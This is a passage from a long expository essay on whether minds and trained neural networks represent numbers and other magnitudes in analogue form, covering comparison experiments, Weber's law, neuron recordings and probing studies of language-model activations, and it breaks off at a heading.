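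The two accounts predict almost the same comparison times for ordinary digits. Krajcsi and colleagues had 18 students compare all pairs from 1 to 9. Moyer and Landauer's equation explained 88 per cent of the variance in the average times, and a version of the network account explained 89 per cent. The researchers therefore taught other students new symbols for 1 to 9, taken from unfamiliar writing systems, so they could control how often each appeared. One group of 14 saw all the symbols equally often, while another group of 13 saw them in roughly the proportions of everyday digits, with the symbol for 1 about ten times as common as the symbol for 9.

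Both groups showed a distance effect, but only the second showed a size effect. An analogue account with proportional noise predicts a size effect in both, because 8 and 9 are harder to tell apart than 1 and 2 however often people see them. The response times alone are weak evidence that the first group had no size effect, because the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −27 to 14 milliseconds per unit, which includes the 5 to 9 milliseconds found with ordinary digits. The error rates are stronger evidence, because they rose by between 0.30 and 0.59 percentage points per unit with ordinary digits, while the interval for the first group was −0.15 to 0.06. Another 14 students who chose the smaller number also showed no size effect, so an advantage for large numbers in "choose the larger" tasks had not hidden it.

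The network account also predicts that the distance effect depends on which numbers appear in the experiment. Suppose an experiment uses only 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. Then 2 is the larger number in one of its five pairings, 3 in two and 7 in three, so the links to "large" differ no more between 3 and 7 than between 2 and 3. If people compare values, 3 and 7 should be much easier to compare than 2 and 3. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017), in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, aimed to distinguish these possibilities. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2026), in *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect*, report that when some numbers were left out, the distance effect followed the links rather than the values.

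This is good evidence that the distance effect can come from something other than the distance between quantities, but weaker evidence against an analogue format. A link to "large" that strengthens steadily from 1 to 9 provides an ordered magnitude that varies with the number, and this magnitude meets Maley's conditions for analogue representation if it represents the number's rank. The nodes are discrete, but the comparison depends on the strength of their links. In the network account, a numeral does not call up a noisy amount like the amount in a collection of dots.

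### Letters and learned orders

People also show distance effects for orderings that involve no amounts. They tend to be faster at judging which of two letters comes later in the alphabet when the letters are far apart. Some of the extra time for neighbouring letters, though, may come from reciting part of the alphabet. Dehaene and colleagues mention similar results for abstract orderings with no physical counterpart.

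In 1972, the psychologist George Potts had people read passages that described an order of four items by giving only neighbouring pairs, like the list of sentences about heights cut down to Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev. People were faster and more accurate when judging distant pairs than neighbouring ones, even though they had never read the distant pairs. If they had stored the sentences as a list, distant pairs should have taken longer, because they need more inferences. People seem to have combined the sentences into a single order, as if they had placed dots on a line.

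Ana is never the shorter person and Dev is never the taller, so someone who remembers only these two ends of the order can answer any question that involves either of them. Tom Trabasso and Christine Riley reduced this problem in 1975 by using six coloured sticks. People learned which stick was longer in each neighbouring pair and then compared all the sticks, and they again answered faster for sticks further apart. During training, each of the four inner sticks was the longer in one pair and the shorter in another, so someone who only counted how often each stick was the longer one couldn't tell the second from the fourth.

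The simplest version of the network account has difficulty explaining this, because it would need some way for links to spread along the order. For instance, a stick might gain a stronger link to "long" because it was longer than a stick that was longer than another. A noisy line accounts for the inner pairs easily. But nobody told Potts's readers how far apart the items were, so their line represented ranks and not amounts. The distance effect for digits could come from a similar line, on which 5 lies between 4 and 6 as E lies between D and F, so the effect alone doesn't establish that people compare quantities.

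The students whom Krajcsi and colleagues taught new symbols might also have learned nine items in order without connecting them closely to numbers. To check, the researchers tested whether students responded faster to an ordinary digit after a new symbol with a nearby value. The effect was not significant in either group, but it was significant when the researchers pooled five experiments. If the students treated the symbols mainly as a list, the missing size effect would be less of a problem for an analogue account of ordinary numbers.

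### One format or both?

If the distance and size effects both come from a single noisy continuum, people with a strong distance effect should also have a strong size effect. Garsmeur and colleagues found this for dots, with a correlation of −0.81 (negative because response times fall with distance and rise with size). For single digits the correlation was only −0.19 and not significant, but among the 25 people who individually showed both effects, it was −0.71. Garsmeur and colleagues suggest that some people may compare numerals as magnitudes while most use a network of symbols. This is possible, but 25 people is a small group, and they didn't identify what made these people different.

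Comparing people's results across tasks has not settled the question either. *A comes before B, like 1 comes before 2* cites two studies that found no significant association between people's performance with numerals and with dots. Garsmeur and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the effects of ratio on single digits and on dots. For decimals and dots, the correlation in their last experiment was only 0.26, and it was not significant. Even the 0.56 correlation might partly reflect general speed, since people who respond slowly have more room for large effects in both tasks.

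The most plausible reading is that people compare two-digit numbers both as wholes and digit by digit. Sass et al. (2013) argue for a hybrid model in which people represent a number as a whole and also represent its digits on separate lines that interact. This can explain both the smooth fall in response times around 55 and the slower responses to incompatible pairs, whereas a single line explains only the first. The model's flexibility is also a weakness, because it can fit many patterns of results unless it specifies when each kind of line dominates. As in Anderson's mimicry argument, response times narrow down the possible combinations of format and process but don't identify a single one.

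People rely more on individual digits as numbers get longer. Dehaene and colleagues report that the time people take to compare numbers of three to six digits depends on whether the numbers are equally long and, if so, on the position of the first digit that differs. Someone comparing 482,117 with 479,650 can skip the matching 4s, compare 8 with 7, and ignore the rest. They find the right place by following rules about symbols. Representing each number as a single magnitude would help little, because the two numbers differ by only about 0.5%. But the person may still compare 8 with 7 on a continuum.

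## Does Weber's law show that the mind stores magnitudes in analogue form?

People who compare two collections of dots at a glance can't be comparing tens and units, because the dots have no digits. They make mistakes that readers of numerals rarely make, and these mistakes follow a pattern that psychologists call Weber's law. The philosopher Jacob Beck argues that this pattern is evidence of analogue representation in the brain.

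### A constant proportion

Under Weber's law, the smallest difference that people can notice between two magnitudes is a fixed fraction of the magnitude they start from. If *I* is the first magnitude and Δ*I* is the difference they need, then

Δ*I* / *I* = *k*,

where *k* is the Weber fraction. With a Weber fraction of 0.2, a person can just tell 10 dots from 12, since 0.2 × 10 = 2. Starting from 50, the same person needs 0.2 × 50 = 10 more dots. Telling 50 from 60 is therefore as hard as telling 10 from 12, and telling 50 from 52 is much harder. As Beck (2023), in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, points out, the ratio also matters when people compare lengths, durations, weights, the loudness of sounds and the saltiness of food.

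Researchers define a "just noticeable" difference by choosing a level of accuracy, such as 75 per cent correct, and a stricter level gives a larger Weber fraction. There is no sharp boundary between noticeable and unnoticeable differences. Beck cites the psychologists Justin Halberda and Darko Odic, who hold that, given enough trials, even a baby could in theory tell 10,001 dots from 10,000 more often than chance.

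### Two scales, one law

Weber's law follows from at least two models of what happens in the head. In one, the internal scale is logarithmic and the noise is constant. A collection of *n* dots produces the value ln *n* plus a random error, which comes from a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ for every *n*. The person picks the collection with the larger value. If the collections have *a* and *b* dots, and *b* is larger, the chance of a correct answer is

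P = Φ( ln(*b*/*a*) / (√2 σ) ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its centre. The √2 is there because both values are noisy. Only the ratio *b*/*a* appears in the formula, so 10 and 12 are exactly as hard to tell apart as 50 and 60. To be right 75 per cent of the time on these pairs, the person needs a σ of about 0.19.

The other model has a linear scale with noise that grows in proportion to the number. Here *n* dots produce the value *n* plus an error with standard deviation *wn*, and the chance of a correct answer is

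P = Φ( (*b* − *a*) / (*w*√(*a*² + *b*²)) ).

Multiplying *a* and *b* by five multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by five, so again only the ratio matters. Accuracy of 75 per cent on 10 and 12 requires a *w* of about 0.19.

The models make almost the same predictions for other ratios too. For two numbers in the ratio 2:3, the logarithmic model predicts 93.3 per cent correct answers and the linear model 92.8 per cent. An experimenter would need roughly ten thousand trials at that ratio to detect the difference. The difference disappears if the linear model multiplies *n* by a random factor exp(ε) instead of adding an error. The logarithm of *n*·exp(ε) is ln *n* + ε, which is the value in the logarithmic model, and taking logarithms never changes which of two numbers is larger. *Weber's law* therefore does not prove that the scale is compressed, as *Weber's Law Doesn't Imply Concave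 Representations or Concave Judgments* (2017) also argues.

Many other scales would also produce Weber's law. If *f*(*n*) is the internal value for *n* dots, a small increase Δ in the number of dots changes that value by about Δ·*f*′(*n*), where *f*′ is the slope of the scale. People notice the increase when this change is large enough compared with the noise σ(*n*), so the increase they need is proportional to σ(*n*)/*f*′(*n*). Any scale obeys Weber's law if this quotient is proportional to *n*. For example, a square-root scale does if its noise also grows with the square root of *n*.

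Response times can help to choose between the models. According to *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined*, the linear model can match people's accuracy, but not their accuracy and response times together. Whichever model is right, the representation meets Maley's conditions for being analogue, because the internal value rises with the number of dots on all of these scales.

### Estimating without counting

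Psychologists attribute quick estimates of number to an approximate number system, which people share with many other animals. In *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind*, Clarke (2023) reviews the evidence that this system differs from counting. Hilary Barth and colleagues asked adults to compare dots with a series of tones, and their errors still depended on the ratio between the two numbers. Tones have no area or density, so people were not just judging how much of the screen the dots covered. Adults can also estimate numbers while repeating a word aloud, which makes counting difficult. When thin lines join the dots in pairs, there seem to be fewer dots, even to people who know about the illusion and try to ignore the lines.

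Clarke explains Weber's law with a football match at which somebody records each goal by pouring a glass of water into the scoring team's bucket. One team's glass holds between 200 and 280 millilitres, and the other's between 220 and 300. If a team wins by two goals to one, its bucket holds at least 400 millilitres and the loser's at most 300, so the winner's bucket is always fuller. At four goals to three, the winner's bucket might hold as little as 800 millilitres and the loser's as much as 900.

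This produces Weber's law only if the glassfuls tend to be too large or too small together. Suppose that a glassful averages 250 millilitres with a standard deviation of 20, or 8 per cent. If somebody uses a single glass of uncertain size throughout the match, the error stays at 8 per cent of the water in the bucket however many goals there are. If each glassful varies independently, some of the errors cancel out. The standard deviation is then 40 millilitres after four goals, which is 4 per cent of the water, and 200 millilitres after a hundred goals, which is 0.8 per cent. A system like this would tell 100 from 120 far more reliably than 10 from 12, contrary to Weber's law.

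Studies of babies provide some evidence about which kind of noise the system has. Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke (2000) showed six-month-olds displays of dots until the babies lost interest, then changed the number and measured whether they looked longer. The researchers controlled for brightness, density and the size of the dots. In Clarke's summary of this line of research, babies who were used to 8 dots looked longer at 16 or at 4, but not at 12. Babies who were used to 16 dots looked longer at 32 or at 8, but not at 12 or 24. Going from 8 to 4 and from 8 to 12 both change the number by four, so the babies weren't responding to the size of the difference. By nine months, babies notice a ratio of 2:3.

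If the noise grew with the square root of the number, as it does when the errors in the glassfuls are independent, 16 and 24 should be slightly easier to tell apart than 4 and 8. The difference divided by the noise would be proportional to 8/√40, or 1.26, for 16 and 24, and to 4/√12, or 1.15, for 4 and 8. But the babies noticed the change between 4 and 8 and not between 16 and 24. This favours proportional noise, but only slightly, and some researchers doubt that looking times are reliable. Clarke answers that Melissa Libertus and Elizabeth Brannon got the same pattern in 2010 with a different method.

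Adults' estimates don't always follow Weber's law. In *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, Testolin and McClelland (2020) re-examined two studies often cited as prime examples of the law and found that the spread of people's estimates grew more slowly than the numbers did. *Measuring quantities using oscillators and pulse generators* describes many timing experiments in which the Weber fraction changes at small and large magnitudes.

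### The Mundurukú

Years of arithmetic lessons might shape how Western adults estimate. In 2004, Pierre Pica and colleagues reported on speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language without words for exact numbers above about five. The Mundurukú compared collections of 20 to 80 dots nearly as well as French adults did, and both groups' accuracy depended on the ratio between the collections. The researchers estimated the internal noise at 0.17 of the number for the Mundurukú and 0.12 for the French. On exact subtraction, the Mundurukú did much worse than the French once the numbers exceeded four or five.

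Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues followed this up in 2008 with a line that had one dot at its left end and ten dots at its right. They asked people to point to where other numbers belonged on the line. On a linear scale, the middle of the line is 5.5. On a logarithmic scale it is √(1 × 10), or about 3.2, because going from 1 to 3.2 and from 3.2 to 10 both mean multiplying by about 3.2. Mundurukú adults and children spaced the numbers roughly logarithmically. American adults spaced small numbers and numerals evenly, but they too compressed the scale for larger collections that they couldn't easily count.

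Pointing to a place on a line requires people to convert an internal value into a position, so it may not reveal the internal scale directly, although it seems to do so in a way that comparisons can't. Somebody with a linear internal scale might take "halfway" to mean "as many times larger than one end as it is smaller than the other", and would then point to the middle for 3. The study establishes that people without much schooling space numbers by ratio when they turn them into distances, but not that the values in their heads have the same spacing.

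### Neurons with a favourite number

In 2003, Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller reported recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had learned to match numbers of dots. A monkey saw between one and five dots, remembered the number for a second, and then judged whether a new display had the same number. Many neurons responded most to one number and less to its neighbours. For example, a neuron that preferred four fired somewhat less for three or five, and less again for two. Neurons that preferred larger numbers had wider response curves. On a logarithmic axis, the curves had about the same width and were more symmetrical. The change in symmetry is better evidence for a logarithmic scale than the change in width, since a linear scale with proportional noise would also produce wider curves for larger numbers.

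Researchers have since found similar neurons in people who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps* summarises recordings from single neurons in the parietal and medial temporal lobes, each of which responded most strongly to a particular number between one and five. Van Dijk, de Jong and colleagues (2022), in *Intracranial recordings show evidence of numerosity tuning in human parietal cortex*, also found tuning to number. People recognise up to about three things at a glance with almost no errors, and Weber's law describes their performance with larger collections, so single-neuron recordings with one to five dots barely reach the range the law describes. In monkeys, Nieder and Katharina Merten later found neurons tuned to numbers up to 30.

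### Beck's argument

Beck set out his argument in *Perception Is Analog* (2019) and gave a shorter version in 2023. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's ability to tell many magnitudes apart follows Weber's law.
2. If a neural magnitude, such as a firing rate, varies with the magnitude it represents, and noise disturbs it, Weber's law is what we should expect.
3. If the brain represents magnitudes by strings of digits, and noise disturbs the digits, there is no particular reason to expect Weber's law.
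4. Analogue vehicles are therefore the best explanation of the law.

To support the second premise, Beck imagines that a 40-inch line usually makes some neurons fire 40 times a second, but sometimes 39 or 41, and less often 38 or 42. As with the noisy marks for digits, the firing rates for neighbouring lengths overlap, so the brain will often confuse this line with a 39-inch line but rarely with a 20-inch one.

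For the third premise, he imagines that the brain stores 40 as the binary numeral 101000 and that noise flips digits at random. Turning 40 into 39 (100111) takes four flips, while turning it into 32 (100000) takes only one. If each digit has a 5 per cent chance of flipping, 40 is nearly 7,000 times as likely to become 32 as to become 39. People would then confuse 40 with 32 much more often than with 39, but they don't.

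Beck accepts that the argument isn't a proof. A digital system could obey Weber's law if somebody tailored its noise to fit, but he thinks this would require ad hoc assumptions.

However, the analogue explanation needs an assumption about noise too. In a footnote, Beck says that a linear scale requires noise that grows with the magnitude, while a logarithmic scale requires constant noise. If firing rates rose linearly with length and had the same noise at every length, 50 and 52 would be as easy to tell apart as 10 and 12. An analogue format therefore explains why people confuse a magnitude mainly with its neighbours, but it doesn't by itself explain why the confusion grows in proportion to the magnitude. The confusion between neighbours is much better evidence for Beck's conclusion than its proportional growth.

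### Noise in a digital code

Beck's comparison depends on ordinary binary numerals. Engineers also use the Gray code, a binary code in which neighbouring numbers differ in a single digit. In this code, 40 is 111100 and 39 is 110100, so one flip can turn 40 into 39. This weakens the third premise but doesn't refute it, because flipping the first digit turns 40 into 23. Random flips in a Gray code would produce small errors mixed with very large ones, whereas people's estimates cluster around the right number.

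A more serious objection is that noise may enter before the brain writes any digits. A clerk might glance at a crowd, form a rough impression of its size and write "40" in a notebook. The numeral is digital and doesn't fade, but it may stand for a crowd of 36 or 45. If the clerk's impressions are noisier for larger crowds, the numbers in the notebook will obey Weber's law. Clarke lists rival views of what the approximate number system represents, including exact numbers represented inaccurately and ranges such as "5 to 7". He thinks that similar noise, in extracting the number from the scene, could account for Weber's law on any of these views.

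Beck could reply that the clerk's rough impression must itself be analogue. This is plausible, especially because the law covers so many magnitudes. Clarke, in *Beyond the Icon*, cites findings that six-month-olds need a ratio of about 1:2 to notice changes in distance, speed, brightness and pitch, as they do for number. It's hard to see how sense organs could respond to brightness without some process that varies with it. But Weber's law would then be evidence only that the brain uses an analogue magnitude at some stage between the eye and the answer, and the brain might still store the result as symbols.

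Clarke and Beck also argued in 2021 that the approximate number system represents numbers themselves, including fractions, and they answered a large set of commentaries on this claim in *Numbers, numerosities, and new directions*. Most of that dispute has little bearing on format. If the system represented the density of dots instead of their number, a firing rate that rose with density would be just as analogue as one that rose with number.

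### Firing that doesn't grow with number

Beck's example uses neurons that fire faster for longer lines, but Nieder and Miller's neurons each fire most for a preferred number. One that prefers four dots fires less for five than for four. Tsouli, Harvey and colleagues describe neurons with preferred amounts for time and size as well in *The role of neural tuning in quantity perception*. The firing rates of these neurons don't rise steadily with the amount, so no single neuron of this type represents number the way the height of a thermometer's column represents temperature.

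Beck had pointed out in 2015 that these neurons' patterns of activity for two numbers become harder to tell apart as the ratio of the numbers approaches 1:1. If the neurons' preferred numbers are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and their response curves have the same width on that scale, then the patterns for 5 and 6 overlap as much as those for 50 and 60. The overlap is a relation between the patterns themselves, and it corresponds to the ratio between the numbers.

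Whether this makes the code analogue depends on the definition. In *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, Gross discusses the philosopher Ned Block's account, which is based on Shepard's second-order isomorphism. In this account, the degree of difference between representations mirrors that between the things represented. Tuned neurons seem to fit this account well, but they fit Maley's less easily because his requires some property of the vehicle to increase or decrease with the number.

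The obvious candidate is the position of the most active neuron in a row ordered from neurons that prefer small numbers to those that prefer large ones. But if an investigator orders the neurons by looking up the number each one prefers, the order comes from the numbers and not from the neurons, as with the invented order for the scrambled thermometer. Tsouli and colleagues report that neurons tuned to quantities form maps on the surface of the brain, which would give the row a physical order. The brain may not use that order, though, just as it may not use the layout of the visual cortex.

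Overlap can't indicate which of two numbers is larger, because the pattern for 5 overlaps with both the pattern for 4 and the pattern for 6. People and monkeys can tell which is larger, so their brains must have another way to order the patterns. They might use a cell with stronger connections from neurons that respond most to larger numbers. Such a cell would fire faster as the number grew, much as Beck supposed.

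Studies have also found evidence of graded firing. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys whose activity varied steadily with the number of dots from 2 to 32. The effect appeared within a tenth of a second and didn't depend on the dots' size, density or colour. The researchers suggest that these neurons may provide input to the tuned ones. A 2026 study of two pigeons, *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, compared neurons that fire more as number increases with neurons that fire less. In both groups, numbers equally spaced on a logarithmic scale were about equally easy to distinguish using the neurons' firing, but numbers equally spaced on a linear scale were not.

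These recordings answer the objection that nothing in the brain increases with number, but they don't establish that animals compare numbers by comparing these firing rates. To show that, an experimenter would have to raise the rates artificially and find that the animal then overestimated the number.

### Precision where it is needed

Efficient coding offers another explanation of the logarithmic scale, which is that a system with limited capacity should be most precise about the amounts it encounters most often. Suppose a system can distinguish only 100 levels of number, and collections of 1 to 10 things are as common around it as collections of 10 to 100. To use every level equally often, it has to give each range 50 levels, although the second range is ten times as wide. If the frequency of *n* is proportional to 1/*n* throughout, the number of levels per unit should also be proportional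 to 1/*n*. Adding up the levels from 1 to *n* then gives a logarithmic scale, and the gap between neighbouring levels grows in proportion to *n*, as in Weber's law.

This derivation holds whether the levels are heights of a column, firing rates or numerals. Digital telephone networks have long used a code with roughly this spacing. They convert each voice sample into eight binary digits, with small steps between levels for weak signals and large steps for strong ones. Engineers chose this spacing because it preserves quiet speech without wasting digits on fine distinctions between loud sounds. Contrary to what Beck suggests, a digital code therefore needs no ad hoc assumptions to have Weber-like precision.

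The efficient coding explanation also depends on assumptions. If the frequency of collections of *n* items fell as 1/*n*² instead of 1/*n*, using every level equally often would produce a scale more compressed than a logarithmic one. A system that aimed to keep its average error small instead would need a different spacing. The explanation is convincing only with independent measurements of how often people meet each number and some reason to think that the brain aims to use its levels equally often.

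Efficient coding also addresses a different question from Beck's. It concerns how much precision each amount should get, and an analogue system can allocate precision this way as well as a digital one. If the efficient coding account is right, the proportionality in Weber's law is not evidence for either format. The clustering of errors around the right answer is still evidence for analogue storage, provided that some of the noise affects the stored vehicles. In the telephone code, as in ordinary binary, one flipped digit can turn a weak signal into a strong one, so such noise could cause errors far from the right answer.

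Experimenters could look for noise in storage by making people remember a number of dots for longer before comparing it with another. If people store the number as a noisy magnitude, their errors should grow gradually with the delay. If they store it as a binary numeral whose digits occasionally flip, most of their answers should stay as accurate as before, but a few should be wildly wrong. The experimenters would have to allow for people who forget the number and guess, since they would make wild errors in either case.

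## What relations appear in the activations of trained networks, and why?

Psychologists have to infer the format of a representation from errors and response times, but researchers can record every activation vector in an artificial network and change it during a run. The vectors have so many distances and directions between them that some may match by chance what researchers are looking for. Each method of reading activations narrows the search by assuming something about the format, which affects what researchers find.

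### Probes for places, dates and grammar

A linear probe predicts a property from a weighted sum of the coordinates of an activation vector **x**. The prediction is **w**·**x** + *b*, and a researcher chooses the weights **w** and the constant *b* to fit examples with known answers. The assumption is that the property rises steadily along some direction in activation space, as temperature does along a thermometer's scale.

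In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran the names of places, people and events through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They saved the activation vector at the last token of each name in every layer, and trained probes on these vectors to predict latitude and longitude or a date. The probes predicted well for names they had not been trained on.

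Testing a probe on names left out of its training rules out simple memorisation, but the probe could still pass if the network used a label-like format. Suppose a network had a separate direction for each country and no information about where in the country a city lies. A probe trained on Paris and Lyon could map the direction for France to a point halfway between them. It would then place Marseille within 500 kilometres of its true position, which would look accurate on a world map. A stricter test leaves out all of France. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries or states, the errors grew, but the probes still did better than chance and tended to get the relative position of the missing region right. This suggests that the models have some large-scale spatial order, though it is less precise than the ordinary test implies.

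John Hewitt and Christopher Manning (2019) looked for a relation between words instead of a property of each word. In a common way of drawing a sentence's grammar, every word except one depends on another. In "The small dog barked", "the" and "small" depend on "dog", and "dog" depends on "barked", so "small" and "barked" are two links apart. As *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) describes their method, a structural probe is a single linear transformation *B*, the same for every sentence, that makes

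‖*B***h**ᵢ − *B***h**ⱼ‖²

as close as possible to the number of links between words *i* and *j*, where **h**ᵢ and **h**ⱼ are their activation vectors. A program then recovers the tree by joining the closest words first and skipping any link that would close a loop. Hewitt and Manning recovered most of the links in English sentences from BERT, a language model released in 2018.

As in the family tree, the squared distances don't indicate which of two linked words is above the other, or whether the link joins a verb to its subject or to its object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) therefore used the direction from one word's point to the other's as well as the distance.

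A structural probe might also rely on meaning. "Dog" and "barked" often appear together, so a probe could learn to link them without any information about grammar. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested this with nonsense sentences that kept ordinary English grammar, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Probes trained on normal sentences did worse on the nonsense, but in most cases still beat simple baselines. The activations therefore carry grammatical structure, but the probes isolate it less well than their scores on normal sentences suggest.

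### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis compares two tables of pairwise distances, much as Shepard and Chipman compared two rankings of US states. One table might list the distances between a network's vectors for "red", "orange" and "blue", and the other might list how different the colours look to people. The rankings agree if red and orange are the closest pair in both tables and red and blue are the furthest apart. Researchers use many more items because three pairs could easily agree by chance. The method doesn't require any single direction to stand for a property, but it usually gives every coordinate equal weight, so if only three of 3,000 coordinates varied with colour, differences in the rest could hide the match.

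In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' vectors for colour terms with CIELAB, a space designed so that distances between colours match how different they look. The models had learned from text alone, but the match was significant, and it was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. The researchers didn't expect a perfect match, because perception is only one influence on how people use colour words. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley found that vectors from an OpenAI text model form a rough loop through red, purple, blue, green, yellow and orange, in the order of the colour wheel. Distances round the loop matched distances on the wheel only loosely.

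Researchers can also specify a shape in advance and look for it. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, started from a table of ideal distances for each of seven shapes. For example, 31 December is next to 1 January on a circle but at the opposite end of a line. For each shape, they fitted a linear projection of the activation vectors to three dimensions that made the distances between the projected vectors as close as possible to the ideal ones. They then measured the remaining error on examples not used for fitting.

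The prompts described three people doing something at different times and ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "The first person that took a bus was". In the activations at the end of the prompt, a circle fitted calendar dates best in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Twentieth-century events fitted a semicircle, and how often people did something fitted a line with logarithmic spacing. When the prompt used the same dates but asked who was born in summer, separate clusters fitted best, so the shape depends on the question as well as the dates. In a separate test with cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map in all three models tested.

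Tiblias and colleagues note that several shapes often fit almost equally well, and that the method can only compare shapes that somebody has proposed. They also warn that the logarithmic spacing might come from their own examples, which were spaced that way. However, the fit was much worse when the labels were randomly shuffled, so the method doesn't find structure everywhere.

A model can have a good fit and still fail to answer the question. The small Qwen model had a better-fitting circle of dates than the small Llama model. But Qwen chose the right one of three names only 36 per cent of the time, close to chance, while Llama was right 81 per cent of the time. Among the three Llama models that Tiblias and colleagues count as beating chance, fit and accuracy correlated at 0.56. This may largely reflect differences between tasks, because questions about seasons, temperature and parts of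 the day had much better fits and higher accuracy than most of the others.

The researchers also added noise to two dimensions that their method identified, and Llama's accuracy fell. Noise in randomly chosen subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Llama's accuracy therefore depends on something in those two dimensions. But noise would also lower accuracy if the points there were arbitrary labels, since it could turn one date's label into another's.

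### King, queen and the words around them

Researchers found relations among word vectors well before today's language models. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, which learns one vector for each word from the words that appear near it. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". The offset from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the offset from "king" to "queen", so it represents a relation that the two pairs share. Tests of such analogies usually exclude the three input words from the possible answers, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

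The pattern of words in text can explain these offsets. Suppose that "crown" appears eight times as often near royal words as near ordinary ones, and that "she" appears four times as often near female words as near male ones. Suppose also that the two effects are independent. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the factors of 8 and 4 into 3 and 2, so we can describe each word by a pair of numbers:

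- man (0, 0) and woman (0, 2);
- king (3, 0) and queen (3, 2).

Then king − man + woman = (3, 0) − (0, 0) + (0, 2) = (3, 2), which is the position of queen. The four points form a parallelogram because being female has the same effect for royal and ordinary people. If "she" were eight times as common near "queen" as near "king", queen would be at (3, 3) and the analogy would be inexact.

### A circle from counts of words

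Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extend this kind of explanation from offsets to curves. They start with how much more often two words appear near each other than they would if writers scattered words at random. Let *P*(*i*, *j*) be how often words *i* and *j* appear together, and *P*(*i*) and *P*(*j*) how often each appears at all. A convenient score is

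*s*(*i*, *j*) = log₂( *P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)) ).

Models like word2vec choose vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors comes close to a score of this kind.

Suppose that the score for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. To keep the sums small, take only January, April, July and October. Let each month appear near another mention of itself four times as often as chance, near a month three months away twice as often, and near the opposite month exactly as often as chance. The scores are then 2, 1 and 0. These vectors produce them:

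- January (1, 1, 0)
- April (1, 0, 1)
- July (1, −1, 0)
- October (1, 0, −1)

For example, January·April = 1×1 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 1, and January·July = 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The first coordinate is the same for every month, and the other two space the months evenly around a circle in calendar order. Any other vectors with the same dot products form a rotated or reflected copy of this arrangement. The table of scores therefore determines the circle, even though the order of the months is not listed in it.

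With all twelve months, the result is a circle with ripples. Each pair of coordinates follows a wave, the first going round once a year, the second twice, and so on. Karkada and colleagues found that the scores for months in English Wikipedia fall roughly exponentially with separation, and proved that the size of the *n*th wave is then proportional to

1 / √(1 + (π*n*σ)²),

at least for many evenly spaced dates. Here σ is the time over which the scores fall to about 37 per cent, measured in half-years. If σ is 1, the second wave is about half as large as the first and the third about a third as large. A plot of the two largest coordinates shows only the circle. This fits Modell and colleagues' observation that months in the language model Mistral 7B, which look circular from above, weave up and down in a third dimension.

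The same reasoning gives an open curve for years, because years don't repeat. Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with word vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, and the shapes matched well for both months and years. For US states, they assumed that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between states, and the predicted patterns again resembled those in the models. The match for states is weaker evidence, because they chose the formula's two constants by eye and left out Gemma's largest pattern, which mostly separated states with two-token names from the other states.

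When they then removed every co-occurrence between months from the data, the vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Words like "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, so "December" and "January" appear with similar words and end up close together. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not. Researchers had already found that offsets similarly survive the removal of every sentence that contains both "king" and "queen".

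### Room to spare

Co-occurrence explains why a circle would be a good arrangement for the months, but a network with enough dimensions doesn't need one. It could give each month its own axis. Every month would then be equally far from every other, so the axes would work like arbitrary labels. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) investigated when this happens. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in stretches of Wikipedia text.

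With only 1,000 dimensions for 10,000 words, the directions for different words had to overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied it mainly for features that occur independently, where overlap is a nuisance. Prieto and colleagues found that overlap can help when words occur together. "Christmas" is more likely to appear when "December" does, so a direction for "December" that partly points towards "Christmas" improves the reconstruction. The months formed a circle for this reason. When the researchers added dimensions, the months' directions moved towards right angles and the circle disappeared, while the Roman numerals from I to X kept their order for longer. A penalty on large weights, which is commonly used to train language models, favours overlapping arrangements even when there are more dimensions.

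The circle is therefore partly a way of saving space. A small network can represent the months in an ordered format, while a larger network trained on the same text can represent them in a label-like one.

Geometry can also come from the task. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict the direction from one US city to another, such as north-west. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so there were no co-occurrences to learn from. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on from the network's vectors, explaining 98 per cent of the variation. When the researchers replaced more than 90 per cent of the dimensions with their average values, leaving only those that carried the coordinates, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent. Removing the coordinates instead reduced it to 22 per cent, about what guessing among four quadrants would give. Subtracting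 one city's coordinates from another's is a simple way to find the direction, so learning the coordinates helps the network do the task.

### The text and the world

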